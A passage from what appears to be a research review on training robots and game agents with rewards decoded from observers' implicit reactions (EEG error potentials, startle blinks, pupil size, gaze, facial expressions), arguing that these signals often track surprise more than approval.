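By contrast, a later positive wave toward the back of the head averaged 5.48 microvolts after the common misses and 5.22 after the rare successes, which was not a significant difference. In the model, e and 1.22k may have roughly cancelled out, though the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two responses were equal. The alpha rhythm, a slower rhythm at the back of the head, weakened much more after the rare successes. A decoder that uses the whole recording could therefore use both activity that mainly marks errors and activity that mainly marks rarity.

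The early dip may partly reflect surprise too. Pezzetta suggests that people expect someone who reaches for a glass to grasp it, because they have seen it happen all their lives. An hour of misses may not overturn that expectation, in which case the misses were still surprising in a way the table doesn't show. Misses also looked different from successful grasps, because the arm swerved only on the way to a miss. People who watch an unfamiliar robot have no such lifetime of experience, so their expectations may follow its recent record more closely.

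People seem to distinguish errors from rare events, at least in their behaviour. In *Disentangling the impacts of outcome valence and outcome frequency*, participants took turns with a supposed partner at a task that required quick key presses. They responded more slowly after seeing the partner make an error than after seeing a correct response, whether the partner was wrong half the time or 80% of the time.

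### When the correct action is the surprise

An experiment by Kobza and Bellebaum gave the opposite result from the early dip in the avatar study. As Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020) describe it in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, people watched a player try to keep track of which of two shells hid a ball. In some trials the observer knew something the player did not, which made the player likely to choose wrongly. In those trials, the negative response was larger when the player chose correctly than when the player chose wrongly.

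This looks like a response to surprise, but the observer may instead have responded to a mistake by the player. A player who believes the ball is on the left and points to the right has made a mistake from the player's own point of view, even if the ball is on the right. Albrecht and Bellebaum consider both readings, and cite an earlier result in which people with more empathy showed a particularly large response in these cases.

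Suppose an observer moves the sugar to a new cupboard while the household robot is out of the kitchen, and the robot later opens that cupboard by accident. The observer may show an error potential because they expected the robot to fail, or because the robot has not done what it was apparently trying to do. In either case, a decoder that treats the response as disapproval would penalize the robot for finding the sugar.

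There are few experiments of this kind, and most compare averages over many trials. None described here trained a decoder on rare errors and then tested it on welcome surprises, which would be the most direct test of what the decoder had learned. Calibrating with equal numbers of right and wrong actions would at least remove the difference in frequency.

### Learning from watched games

Xu and colleagues tested their decoder on a different game from the one used to train it. It scored 0.81 on the maze after training on the egg game, and 0.69 after training on the cursor game. The decoder had evidently learned something more general than the look of one screen. But if the observers expected correct moves in both games, either a surprise detector or an error detector would transfer. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the agent made wrong moves in the recording sessions, so the size of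 this problem is unknown.

Xu and colleagues also found that the decoder recognized 77% of mistakes in which the agent moved to a wrong square of the maze and 72% of those in which it stayed still. Nine of the ten mistakes it recognized best were moves. They think some errors may matter more to people than others and so produce a more noticeable response. But a wrong move is also easier to see than a failure to move, so the difference doesn't necessarily reflect how bad the observer thought the mistake was.

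Getting a response to every move the agent made during training required about 2,070 responses per person on average. At one move every 1.5 seconds, a single training run would take about 52 minutes, but each person's session with a game lasted less than 15 minutes, and the published curves average ten runs. Many of the responses must therefore have been reused or simulated.

Their main method is more economical. Before training starts, the observer watches 10 or 20 games, generated by a search procedure that tries out moves and gradually favours those that have led to wins. The software then looks for a policy that gives high probability to moves without an error potential and low probability to moves with one. It derives from that policy an estimate, Q(s, a), of how good each action a is in each situation s. The extra reward for moving from s to the next situation s′ is

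extra reward = Q(s, a) + t(s) - γ × (the highest value of Q(s′, a′) + t(s′) over the next actions a′)

where t is a correction that depends only on the situation and γ is slightly below or equal to 1, to discount the future. An action earns extra when it looks better than the value of the situation it leads to can explain. Because the software assumes that the observer's judgements follow probabilities, a few wrong labels do less damage than they would if it took every label as certain.

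With 20 games, this method needed about 506 responses per person, a 75.56% reduction. Xu and colleagues report that it made training 2.25 times as fast. The participants watched pre-generated games, not the agent that later learned from their responses.

People who labelled moves by pressing keys did worse than the decoder. At the slowest pace, they caught 53.4% of the agent's mistakes, even after the team excluded the quarter of participants who labelled fewer than half the moves. This supports the case for implicit reactions, but the key-pressers were anonymous online workers, who may have paid less attention than laboratory volunteers.

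### A simulated arm and twelve stored recordings

The robot-arm experiment in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* used a public dataset from twelve people who had watched a real robot. The labels recorded whether the robot had made an error in each trial. To decode one person's responses, the team used a network trained on the other eleven, which was typically 70% to 90% accurate. The brain-based part of the reward was 1 - p, where p is the estimated probability of an error potential. The task's own reward covered success and collisions.

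In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain-based reward, 54% with the dense reward, and none with the task's sparse reward alone. Kim, Shin and Lee call the brain-based and dense-reward results comparable, which is defensible given how much individual runs varied, but the averages are not especially close. The master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) contains the same method and the same table of results, so it is not a replication.

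Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same twelve recordings with a longer training period and a reward of 0.5 - p. They multiplied this by a weight before adding it to the task's reward, and tried several weights:

| Weight of the brain-based reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 |
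| 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |

At a weight of 0.3, most participants' recordings led to faster learning than the sparse reward did. At 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions on average but rarely finished the task. Kim and colleagues suspect that the larger weight amplified noise in the brain signals and made the arm too cautious. In the earlier experiment, however, the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best.

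Nobody watched the simulated arm in either experiment. The software replayed people's stored responses to a different robot, and neither paper gives a rule for matching those responses to the arm's actions. If the software played the recordings in an order unrelated to the arm's actions, the reward carried no information about which actions were good. If it chose an "error" recording whenever the arm did something wrong, it must already have had a way to identify wrong actions, and the decoder only added noise to those labels. In either case, the experiments do not show that an arm can learn from people who watch it.

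They cannot separate error from surprise either. Kim, Shin and Lee describe the errors in the dataset as robotic actions that "violated expected behavior", so the wrong actions were also the unexpected ones. Training on eleven people and testing on the twelfth does not help, since all twelve saw the same kind of session and presumably found the errors surprising for the same reasons.

### What faster learning proves

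In the games, the agents' faster learning is good evidence that the signal contains useful information. People's responses were attached to particular moves in the maze, and a reward unrelated to the quality of those moves would be unlikely to more than double the speed of learning. For the arm, faster learning is weaker evidence because it is unclear how the responses were paired with actions. A control run with the same decoder outputs in random order would show whether their content mattered.

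But a signal can be useful without being an evaluation. The household robot's confident observer, for example, is surprised only by failures. Someone watching an agent in a simple maze is in much the same position, because they can easily see the best move and may well expect it. The speed-up shows that responses were related to good moves in that maze, with those observers, but not which property of the moves produced the responses.

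The task's own reward also limits what can go wrong. Xu and colleagues multiply the extra reward by a weight that starts at 3 and shrinks to about 1.1 after 80 games and about 0.02 after 400. By then the agent is learning almost entirely from winning and losing, so misleading advice from the early games has largely lost its influence. Training stops only when the agent has won 32 games in a row, so every completed run ends with a winning agent, and the experiment measures how soon it gets there. The experiment doesn't test what the agent would have learned from the observers' reactions alone.

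In the arm experiments the weight stayed constant, but the engineers still chose the measures of success: completed tasks, collisions and deviation from a predefined path. Kim, Shin and Lee interpret the smaller deviation as closer agreement with users' preferences, although no user had rated or even seen the arm's movements. To tell whether the arm was following a reward based on surprise or one based on approval, an experiment would need a case where the two differ. A good test would be a shortcut that was unusual but safe and welcome to the observer, because a reward based on surprise would discourage it.

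### When no error potential appears

Most of an agent's actions draw no detectable error potential, so it matters a great deal how a system treats those actions. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes systems that make an action less likely after an error potential and more likely otherwise. Xu and colleagues count a move without an error potential as correct. In the arm experiment where the reward was 0.5 - p, an action with a p of 0.1 received +0.4 before weighting.

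The observer may have approved of the action, not cared about it, or disliked it but seen it coming. They may also not have been looking, since error potentials depend on attention. When the robot fails in front of an observer who doubted it would succeed, there may be little response. If the decoder puts p at 0.2, the failure earns a reward of +0.3. A surprising success with a p of 0.8 would earn -0.3.

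Scoring silence as zero instead of positive does little to solve this, because rewards of -p, 0.5 - p and 1 - p differ only by a constant. If every attempt lasts the same number of steps, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's total, so the best policy stays the same and an expected failure still earns more than a startling success. If an attempt ends when the job is done, the constant affects how long the agent should take. With a reward of 1 - p, the agent can collect more by delaying the end of the job, provided it can do so without startling anyone. With -p, every step lowers the total, so the agent can get more reward by finishing sooner.

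Decoding errors make silence even less informative. On average, the maze decoder of Xu and colleagues correctly classified 73% of wrong moves and 70% of correct ones. If an agent makes mistakes a fifth of the time, a move that triggers no detection has about a 9% chance of being wrong. If it makes mistakes four-fifths of the time, as a beginner might, that chance rises to about 61%, so an agent that treats silence as approval will reinforce a mistake more often than not.

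This calculation assumes that the decoder detects the same share of errors throughout. It may detect a smaller share when errors are common, because error potentials were smaller in the experiments with high error rates. An observer who has watched a robot that is still learning knock over several cups may hardly react to the next one, even though correction is most useful at that stage.

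## Startle, pupil dilation and gaze shifts

Few people would wear EEG electrodes while a robot does housework. Cameras can record startle blinks, pupil dilation and gaze shifts from a distance, so these seem like attractive alternatives. All three respond strongly to sudden, exciting or new events, whether or not the observer welcomes them. Each can also provide some information about value, but only under particular conditions.

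### The startle reflex

Startle is a fast defensive reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus, such as a pan crashing to the floor behind someone. In *The startle response in psychophysiological research modulating effects of contextual parameters*, Deuter describes startle as a basic reflex that occurs in many species and involves only a few synapses in the brain stem. Researchers usually measure it by the eyeblink. They place electrodes over the muscle below one eye, play a short burst of white noise through headphones and record how strongly the muscle contracts. *Women with Multiple Chemical Sensitivity Have Increased Harm Avoidance* used the strongest contraction between 20 and 120 milliseconds after the noise began. By then, a person can hardly have worked out what made the noise, let alone whether it did any harm.

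The startle reflex weakens with repetition, so the same researchers played 12 bursts to let it settle before the main part of their experiment. If the household robot kept dropping trays, the observer would probably blink less strongly at the tenth than at the first, but might be angrier about it.

A blink seems to reflect more than abruptness. Lang, Bradley and Cuthbert reported in the 1990s that people blink harder at a burst of noise while looking at unpleasant pictures, and less hard while looking at pleasant ones. They explain this by "motivational priming", in which an unpleasant scene prepares a person for defence and so strengthens defensive reflexes, while a pleasant scene does the opposite. According to *in the face of anger*, the pattern also holds when a light or a touch causes the blink, and when sounds, films or smells replace the pictures.

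Blink size seems to depend more on valence than on arousal. Schupp, Cuthbert and colleagues (1997), in *Probe P3 and blinks*, recorded the blink and the brain's P3 response to the same bursts of noise. Blinks were larger during unpleasant pictures than during pleasant ones, while the P3 depended mainly on arousal and was smaller during emotional pictures. Cuthbert, Schupp and colleagues (1998) describe the same pattern in *Probing affective pictures*.

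### Why a robot could not easily use it

In these experiments, the picture and the noise are separate, and the size of the blink reflects how pleasant the picture is when the noise comes, not whether the noise itself signals something good or bad. When a robot drops a pan, the crash is both the outcome that matters and the stimulus that causes the blink. An observer who was enjoying a film may blink less than one who was reading a worrying letter, even if both mind the crash equally.

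To measure how the observer felt about an outcome, the robot would have to startle the observer on purpose after its action, and few people would keep a robot that did this after every action. The method also needs careful control. In *Cognitive mechanisms of diazepam administration*, researchers played 95-decibel bursts of noise 1.5, 4.5 or 7.5 seconds after each picture appeared, and left some trials silent so that people could not learn when to expect the noise.

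The outcomes would also have to be more emotionally arousing than most housework. In *Effects of Picture Size Reduction and Blurring on Emotional Engagement*, people blinked less during pictures of erotic couples than during any other kind, and more during pictures of threat and mutilation. No other differences between kinds of picture reached significance. The textbook chapter *Physiological Measures of Emotion* accordingly calls startle a pure measure of valence in high-arousal situations, and an outcome like a chipped mug is unlikely to cause that much arousal.

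General unease also affects the reflex. In *Additive Effects of Threat-of-Shock and Picture Valence on Startle Reflex Modulation*, people blinked harder when they knew they might receive an electric shock. The increase was similar for pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures, so the difference between pleasant and unpleasant remained. This suggests that an observer who is nervous around the robot would blink harder after both its successes and its failures. Comparing many of that person's blinks might still reveal the valence, but a single large blink could follow a success or a failure.

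The pattern also varies between people. *Physiological reactivity at rest and in response to social or emotional stimuli*, a review of research on traumatic brain injury, describes experiments in which the usual ordering of blinks was weaker or missing in people with such injuries, who are among those who might benefit most from a robot's help.

### Pupils and emotional arousal

Hess and Polt reported in 1960 that people's pupils widened at pleasant pictures and narrowed at unpleasant ones. If so, researchers could measure approval and disapproval directly with a camera. But this early research used as few as five people and five pictures, and others struggled to replicate the results. Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues (2008) tested the idea more carefully in *The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation*.

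The researchers showed 27 students 96 pictures of people for six seconds each, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. The pleasant and unpleasant pictures had similar average arousal ratings (5.5 and 5.9, against 3.4 for the neutral ones). Because bright images make pupils narrow, the researchers used greyscale pictures and matched the three sets for average brightness and spread of brightness.

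Pupils narrowed when a picture appeared, then widened again. From about two seconds on, they were wider for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones. The difference between pleasant and unpleasant pictures was not significant (p = 0.09), and no difference appeared among the most arousing pictures. Pictures that produced wider pupils also tended to produce larger rises in skin conductance. Unlike pupil width, heart rate distinguished unpleasant pictures from pleasant ones, slowing by an average of 1.76 beats per minute during unpleasant pictures, 0.87 during pleasant ones and 0.81 during neutral ones.

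Other experiments have found wider pupils only for unpleasant material. In *Ability to Maintain Internal Arousal and Motivation Modulates Brain Responses to Emotions*, pupils were no wider for positive pictures than for neutral ones. *As Far as the Eye Can See* reports that unpleasant material widened pupils the most, but notes that the unpleasant pictures and sounds may have been more arousing.

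The same imbalance is likely in a kitchen, where a smashed glass causes more arousal than a delivered one. A decoder trained on pupil data there might learn to treat dilation as a sign of failure, and so penalize the robot for finding a lost wedding ring.

### Pupils and surprise in a card game

Arousing events are often surprising too. In *Pupil Dilation Signals Surprise*, Preuschoff, ’t Hart and Einhäuser (2011) used a gamble that separates surprise from winning and losing. Twelve people played 90 rounds by listening alone, so that changes on a screen could not affect their pupils. In each round, they bet a dollar on whether the second of two cards, numbered from 1 to 10, would be higher or lower than the first. They then heard the first card and, five seconds later, the second. Someone who has bet on "lower" and hears a 9 first has eight chances in nine of winning.

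Preuschoff and colleagues define risk as the squared prediction error that a player should expect on average. Their measure of surprise, the risk prediction error, is the squared error that actually occurs minus the risk. With a win worth +1 and a loss worth -1, this gives

risk = 1 - m²

risk prediction error = d² - risk

For the household robot, the confident observer (m = +0.8) and the doubtful one (m = -0.8) both face a risk of 0.36. An unexpected outcome gives a d of +1.8 or -1.8, so the risk prediction error is 3.24 - 0.36 = 2.88 in both cases. An expected outcome gives an error of 0.04 - 0.36 = -0.32. Squaring d removes its sign, so equally unexpected successes and failures give the same error.

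After the second card, players' pupils were wider when the result was surprising. The difference was significant from 0.79 to 1.56 seconds after the card and clearest at 1.12 seconds, when the correlation between pupil size and risk prediction error was 0.76. Pupil size did not differ significantly between wins and losses at any moment. The correlation appears to be between averages over many rounds, judging by its p-value of 0.0003, so a single dilation would be a much less reliable sign of surprise.

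The first card had a similar effect. Pupils widened most when it was a 1 or a 10, which settled the bet. The amount of widening had no detectable relation to the chance of winning, so a card that guaranteed the dollar and a card that lost it had about the same effect. Twelve people are too few to rule out a small difference, but it would have to be much smaller than the effect of surprise.

The game cannot show which kind of surprise the pupil responds to. At 1.12 seconds, the size of d fitted the pupil data slightly better than the risk prediction error did, but the two have a correlation of 0.96 across the possible results. Because the stake was always a dollar, surprisal also rose and fell with the size of d. An experiment with varying stakes could separate surprisal from the size of d.

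### Light, effort and learned value

Outside a laboratory, light is the most obvious problem. Even in the matched picture sets used by Bradley and colleagues, the brightness of individual pictures strongly predicted pupil size two to six seconds after they appeared. If a robot opened the curtains, the observer's pupils would narrow even if the observer welcomed the daylight.

Mental effort widens pupils too. *Pupillary and Microsaccadic Responses to Cognitive Effort and Emotional Arousal* describes an experiment by Kahneman and Beatty in which people's pupils widened as they had to remember more digits. An observer who is adding up bills while the robot sweeps could therefore appear to react to the sweeping.

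Timing makes it harder to match a dilation to its cause. In *Statistical learning attenuates visual activity only for attended stimuli*, unexpected images made pupils wider than expected ones did, but the difference was significant only from 1.5 to 2.8 seconds after the image appeared. In Xu and colleagues' video games, the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, so the dilation after one move would overlap with the next move or two. The image experiment also found no detectable effect when people were attending to something else, although the effect did not differ reliably between that condition and the one where they attended to the images.

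Repeating an event might help separate arousal from surprise. A response to surprise should fade as the event becomes familiar, so dilation that persists is more likely to reflect arousal. Snowden, O'Farrell and colleagues (2016) found in *The pupil's response to affective pictures* that pupils stayed wider for fearful pictures than for neutral ones even after people had seen the pictures repeatedly.

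Some evidence also suggests that pupils reflect learned value. In *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (2017), people moved through a sequence of states towards a reward. After a single reward, their pupils responded differently to a state they had met on the way. The researchers checked whether brightness or novelty could explain the change and concluded that it reflected learning from the reward. They left open whether the pupil followed the state's value or a prediction error. Arousal is another possibility, since people may become excited when they recognize that a reward is near. If so, a state that had led to a shock might have a similar effect.

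### Bayesian surprise and where people look

The eyes move much faster than the pupil changes size, and they also show which event the observer is attending to. Research on what attracts them has made much use of Bayesian surprise, which Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define as the distance between the observer's beliefs before and after an observation. For a list of separate hypotheses, the formula is

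Bayesian surprise = sum over all hypotheses of (belief after) × log₂(belief after / belief before)

Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow". Suppose an observer thinks the household robot is either a reliable model that succeeds nine times in ten or a faulty one that succeeds one time in ten. A newcomer considers the two equally likely, while a regular is 99% sure that the robot is reliable. Both then see it fail:

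| Observer | Belief that it is reliable, before | Same belief, after | Surprisal of the failure | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 50% | 10% | 1.00 bit | 0.53 wows |
| Regular | 99% | 92% | 3.21 bits | 0.15 wows |

The failure is much less likely for the regular, but it changes the newcomer's beliefs more. The formula does not include valence. If the newcomer had seen a success instead, the belief would have risen to 90% and the surprise would again have been 0.53 wows.

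To test whether surprise attracts the eyes, Itti and Baldi recorded eight people's gaze as they watched clips of crowded outdoor scenes, video games and television. Four people watched each clip. A program analysed small patches of the image with simulated detectors for colour, motion and other simple features, and measured surprise by how much each patch changed the detectors' estimates of what was there. Of 10,192 gaze shifts, 72% went to places with above-average surprise. The figure rose to 84% for places where all four viewers looked at once. Surprise was nearly 20% better than the next-best measure at distinguishing the places people looked at from random ones.

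This is good evidence that unexpected visual changes attract the eyes, but the program did not model the viewers' beliefs. A robot that quietly fills the sugar bowl with salt would astonish an observer but barely register as surprising in the program. A curtain that suddenly flaps would register as very surprising, even if the observer thought nothing of it. Viewers also shifted their gaze about 1.7 times a second, so a single glance at the robot may mean very little.

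Looking time may not rise steadily with surprise. Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022) found in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* that monkeys attended more to moderately surprising events than to very predictable or very surprising ones, and they describe the same preference in humans. If this preference holds for someone watching a robot, a short look could follow either a routine action or a very surprising one.

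### Where people look when they choose

Gaze follows value more closely when people have to choose between things they can see. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues asked 30 people to compare pairs of AI-generated images. Each person saw 60 pairs, with the text the images were meant to illustrate, and pressed a key for the image they preferred. Each choice took 11 seconds on average.

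For most of that time, people divided their gaze about evenly between the two images. In the last second before the key press, their gaze shifted toward the image they would choose, and by the moment of choice they were looking at it about 80% of the time. The image they looked at last predicted the choice with 76% accuracy, while the image they looked at first did not predict it. A classifier that excluded the last look still reached 68%, because people spent slightly longer on the chosen image (2.30 seconds against 2.13) and returned to it more often.

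People had to choose an image even if they disliked both, so the one they preferred is not necessarily one they liked. The late gaze shift may also reflect the answer they were about to give more than how much they liked the image. Asking them to pick the worse image would help separate the two, because they would then choose the image they liked less.

The two gaze experiments suggest when surprise will influence gaze more than value, and when the reverse will happen. Itti and Baldi's viewers had nothing to decide and watched moving scenes in which new things kept happening. In the other experiment, people compared two still pictures, with no sudden events and no time limit. An observer who glances up when the robot drops something is more like Itti and Baldi's viewers, while someone choosing between two table settings the robot has laid out is more like the people comparing pictures. Real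 situations can mix the two, and neither experiment shows what happens when a startling event interrupts a choice.

### Gaze in reward models

Developers of language models have begun to use gaze in reward models, which predict whether a person would prefer one answer to another. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded 59 online workers who asked language models about topics they chose. Webcam software estimated where the workers were looking, and the website tracked the mouse. In 695 comparisons, workers saw two answers side by side and reported which they preferred.

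The method assumes that people who like an answer spend more time on it and read more of it, so the reward model used features such as reading time and the furthest point reached in each answer. It predicted workers' preferences with 64% accuracy, compared with about 55% for models given only the text. However, Chang and colleagues used all the comparisons to choose the 50 most useful features, including the ones they later tested the model on, so the 64% is probably too high. With all the features, the accuracy was 61%.

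Reading time depends on more than whether the reader likes the answer. Workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. Long answers required scrolling, which made the mouse follow the eyes more closely. Workers could also have lingered over an answer because it surprised or confused them. The stated preferences reduce this problem somewhat, because the model learned from them what a long look usually meant in this task. A system without such labels would have to assume what a long look meant.

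Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. A larger language model scored their answers from 1 to 10 before and after training. Scores rose by an average of 0.12 points with a text-only reward model, 0.19 with gaze and mouse data, and 0.35 with mouse data but no gaze. Chang and colleagues suspect that the version with gaze learned from noise in the webcam recordings.

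Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, also report that eye-tracking features made reward models more accurate. They used models to generate the eye movements a reader might make, rather than recording people as they read the answers. This artificial gaze may show which words readers tend to dwell on, but it cannot show whether a particular reader was pleased or surprised.

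Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest using gaze to find preference labels that may be unreliable. In their experiment, people switched their gaze between the images 0.38 times a second when they had low confidence in their choice and 0.31 times when they had high confidence. The number of switches distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer. A reward model could learn preferences from the key presses and use gaze as a measure of uncertainty, giving less weight to choices that followed a lot of switching.

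## Facial changes: displeasure, confusion and surprise

A camera that can follow an observer's pupils can also record the rest of the face. Facial expressions are harder to interpret than they look, because people use the same muscles when they are annoyed, puzzled, concentrating or surprised. Most people would take a frown at a broken cup for displeasure and a smile at a delivered one for approval, though the observer may only be puzzled or surprised.

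### Action units

Researchers usually describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Friesen published in 1978. It breaks an expression into numbered movements called action units, such as lowering the brows. Trained coders can mark these frame by frame, and software can estimate their strength from ordinary video. Electrodes on the skin can detect muscle activity too slight to see.

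| Movement | Action unit | States it can accompany |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered brows | 4 | displeasure, concentration, confusion, surprise |
| Raised brows | 1 and 2 | pleasant or unpleasant surprise |
| Raised lip corners (a smile) | 12 | pleasure, amusement, encouragement, frustration |
| Widened eyes and dropped jaw | 5 and 26 | surprise, in the textbook expression |

The muscle that lowers the brows responds to both negative feelings and mental effort, according to *Corrugator activity confirms immediate negative affect in surprise* (Topolinski and Strack, 2015). An observer who frowns as the robot hands over the right spoon may therefore be reacting to the recipe, not the robot. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and cite research by Hoque and others that compared delighted smiles with frustrated ones. People also read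 surprised faces as positive or negative depending on the context, according to *Effect of empathy trait on attention to various facial expressions*.

Confusion should have its own category. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, treat it as partly a feeling and partly a state of thinking. They cite Rozin and Cohen, who found that college students often chose confusion to describe the expressions they saw, and that it showed mainly around the eyes. Yet most software for recognizing expressions sorts faces into happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt and neutral, so a confused face has to get one of those labels. If the software labels lowered brows as anger, a robot that confuses its observer by detouring around a wet floor will be penalized for the detour.

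### Surprised people who don't look surprised

Since Darwin, textbooks have described a surprised face as one with raised brows, wide eyes and an open mouth. Reisenzein, Bördgen and colleagues (2006) looked for this face in eight experiments, reported in *Evidence for Strong Dissociation Between Emotion and Facial Displays*. They first let people get used to a pattern and then broke it. In the first experiment, 60 students reacted to the position of a dot on a screen, and after many similar trials the words around the dot suddenly looked different. According to Schuetzwohl and Reisenzein, the unexpected events in the series also included a simulated computer breakdown and the participant's own face at the end of a set of portraits.

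Most participants said they were surprised, and measures such as slower reactions supported their reports. But only 4% to 25% showed any part of the textbook expression, usually just raised brows, and nobody showed all three parts. Stronger surprises, more complex events and changes in the social setting made no difference to their expressions. Electrodes detected few hidden brow movements, and in one experiment most people's brow-raising muscle became less active. Yet most participants believed they had looked very surprised.

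*Distinct temporal features of genuine and deliberate facial expressions of surprise* reports that genuine displays consisted mainly of raised brows and eyelid movements, much as the textbooks describe. This is compatible with the finding that surprised people seldom make an expression, because they may use their brows and eyelids when they do. How often they make the expression matters more for building a decoder, though. If an observer's brows stay still when the robot succeeds, that is poor evidence that they expected it to.

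Brow raising may also depend on something other than surprise. Reisenzein and colleagues describe an experiment in which about half of the children raised their brows at a buzzing clock hidden behind an object, but only about 5% did when the clock was in full view. The children may have raised their brows because they were looking for the source of the noise. If so, a crash in the next room could affect the face more than the same crash in front of the observer.

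### Whether surprise is briefly unpleasant

Psychologists disagree about whether surprise is pleasant, unpleasant or neither. If it is unpleasant, even a welcome surprise could produce a moment of displeasure, and a decoder that correctly recognized displeasure would still penalize the robot.

Topolinski and Strack argue that surprise begins with a brief negative feeling. An unexpected event is harder to process, they suggest, and the discomfort makes people switch from routine thinking to more careful thinking. To test whether surprise begins negatively, they had 28 people read 44 trivia statements. Half were unsurprising, such as the fact that women live longer than men, and half were surprising, such as the claim that a man named Johnny Walker invented matches. None of the statements related to the reader's own interests.

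The brow-lowering muscle was more active during the surprising statements (p = 0.014), while the muscles for smiling and raising the brows showed no detectable difference. This could reflect a brief negative feeling, or mental effort, since a surprising statement takes more thought. Topolinski and Strack acknowledge this alternative and their small sample. The evidence that surprise affected the three muscles differently was only marginal (p = 0.060).

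Noordewier and van Dijk (2018), in *Surprise*, used a more enjoyable event. Participants viewed sets of building pictures and reported whether the last picture in each set contained any green. In the final trial, a moving image of a puppy appeared instead of the question. The 52 people in the analysis rated it surprising (6.00 out of 7) and positive (5.85). A second experiment also included an unpleasant surprise.

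People's faces looked less positive just after a pleasant surprise than they did later, according to software that rated each face's overall positivity. Faces after good and bad surprises were similar at first, then diverged. The pattern was clearest in the more expressive participants. But human coders who marked individual facial movements found little movement at first and more smiling later. So the early faces may have looked less positive because people had not yet smiled, rather than because they were displeased.

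The delay matters for a robot whether or not the first moment is unpleasant. In one of Reisenzein and colleagues' experiments, people who unexpectedly saw their own photograph slightly lowered their brows, and their smiling muscle became active one to three seconds later. An observer who doubted the household robot might look blank or puzzled for a second after it succeeds and only then look pleased. A decoder that used only the first second would miss the pleasure. Waiting longer would help, but the robot may have done something else by then.

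### Seventeen observers and a taxi

In 2020, Cui and colleagues trained a program on the facial reactions of people who had not been told to teach it or to react. They believed this was the first attempt to learn from uninstructed reactions. Their approach, EMPATHIC, first learns how reactions relate to rewards in a task where the rewards are known, then uses that relation to infer rewards in other tasks.

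Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi move around an eight-by-eight grid. It received +6 for picking up a passenger, -1 for hitting a roadblock and -5 for hitting a parked car. To make the observers care, the team gave each of them $12 in poker chips. In each of three sessions, they spent $4 to lease a taxi, then gained or lost a dollar for every point. They could choose which taxi to lease, but didn't know that the choice affected only its appearance. The team told them only that it would record their reactions "for research purposes".

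Because the observers' earnings depended on the taxi, Cui and colleagues could label each reaction with the reward the taxi had just received, without asking observers what their expressions meant. The labels therefore describe what happened to the observer's money, which should match the reaction's valence well as long as the observer cared about it.

Six of the researchers first tried the task. They watched the observers' faces beside a version of the game that disguised the objects as coloured shapes, then guessed how the three objects ranked in reward. They scored the guesses with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores -1, and random guesses average 0. With three objects, swapping the roadblock and the parked car gives a score of 1/3. The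 researchers' individual averages ranged from -0.176 to 0.569, with an overall mean of 0.209. The faces therefore contained useful information, but most of the researchers could not extract much of it.

The program used OpenFace to measure action units and head position in each video frame. A neural network then estimated the probability that the taxi had just received +6, -1 or -5. To rank the objects, the program scored all six ways of assigning the three rewards to them. If the estimates after an encounter with object A were 0.5 for +6, 0.3 for -1 and 0.2 for -5, the program multiplied the score of each assignment that gave A +6 by 0.5, and did the same for the other two rewards with their probabilities. It repeated this for every encounter and picked the assignment with the highest score.

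Cui and colleagues tested the program on one session from each person that they had left out of training. Its rankings were significantly better than random ones (p = 0.0024). Training also included predicting gestures that two of the researchers had marked by hand, but the result remained significant without this extra task (p = 0.0207). The training data included other sessions with the same 17 people, so the test did not show that the program would work on a stranger's face.

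### What the observers may have expected

At the start and after every encounter, the taxi chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, so it did not always try to earn money. It also had a 0.1 probability of choosing again at each step. A third of these choices would have repeated the current plan, so this rule changed the plan about once in 15 steps. Cui and colleagues added it partly because they suspected that violating the observers' expectations would make them react more.

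If so, the design deliberately mixed surprise into the reactions. How much this matters depends on what the observers expected, which the experiment did not measure. Suppose one observer had worked out that the taxi hit all three kinds of object about equally often. Another assumed that a taxi would look for passengers and expected one in 80% of encounters, with 10% for each kind of crash. The first would expect an average reward of 0, and the second an average of +4.2:

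| Encounter | Reward | d, all equally likely | d, passengers expected | Surprisal, passengers expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | +6 | +6 | +1.8 | 0.32 bits |
| Roadblock | -1 | -1 | -5.2 | 3.32 bits |
| Parked car | -5 | -5 | -9.2 | 3.32 bits |

For the first observer, the signed prediction error equals the reward, so the ranking test cannot distinguish them. For the second observer, a decoder that detected only surprisal could correctly rank passengers above both kinds of crash, but it could order the crashes only by chance because they are equally unexpected.

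The real observers' reactions had a similar limitation. When Cui and colleagues counted which events came before each gesture, the patterns for -1 and -5 looked very similar. The observers' faces may have reflected how unexpected a crash was, or only whether the outcome was good or bad. The observers could also see where the taxi was heading, so many crashes were probably no surprise by the time they happened.

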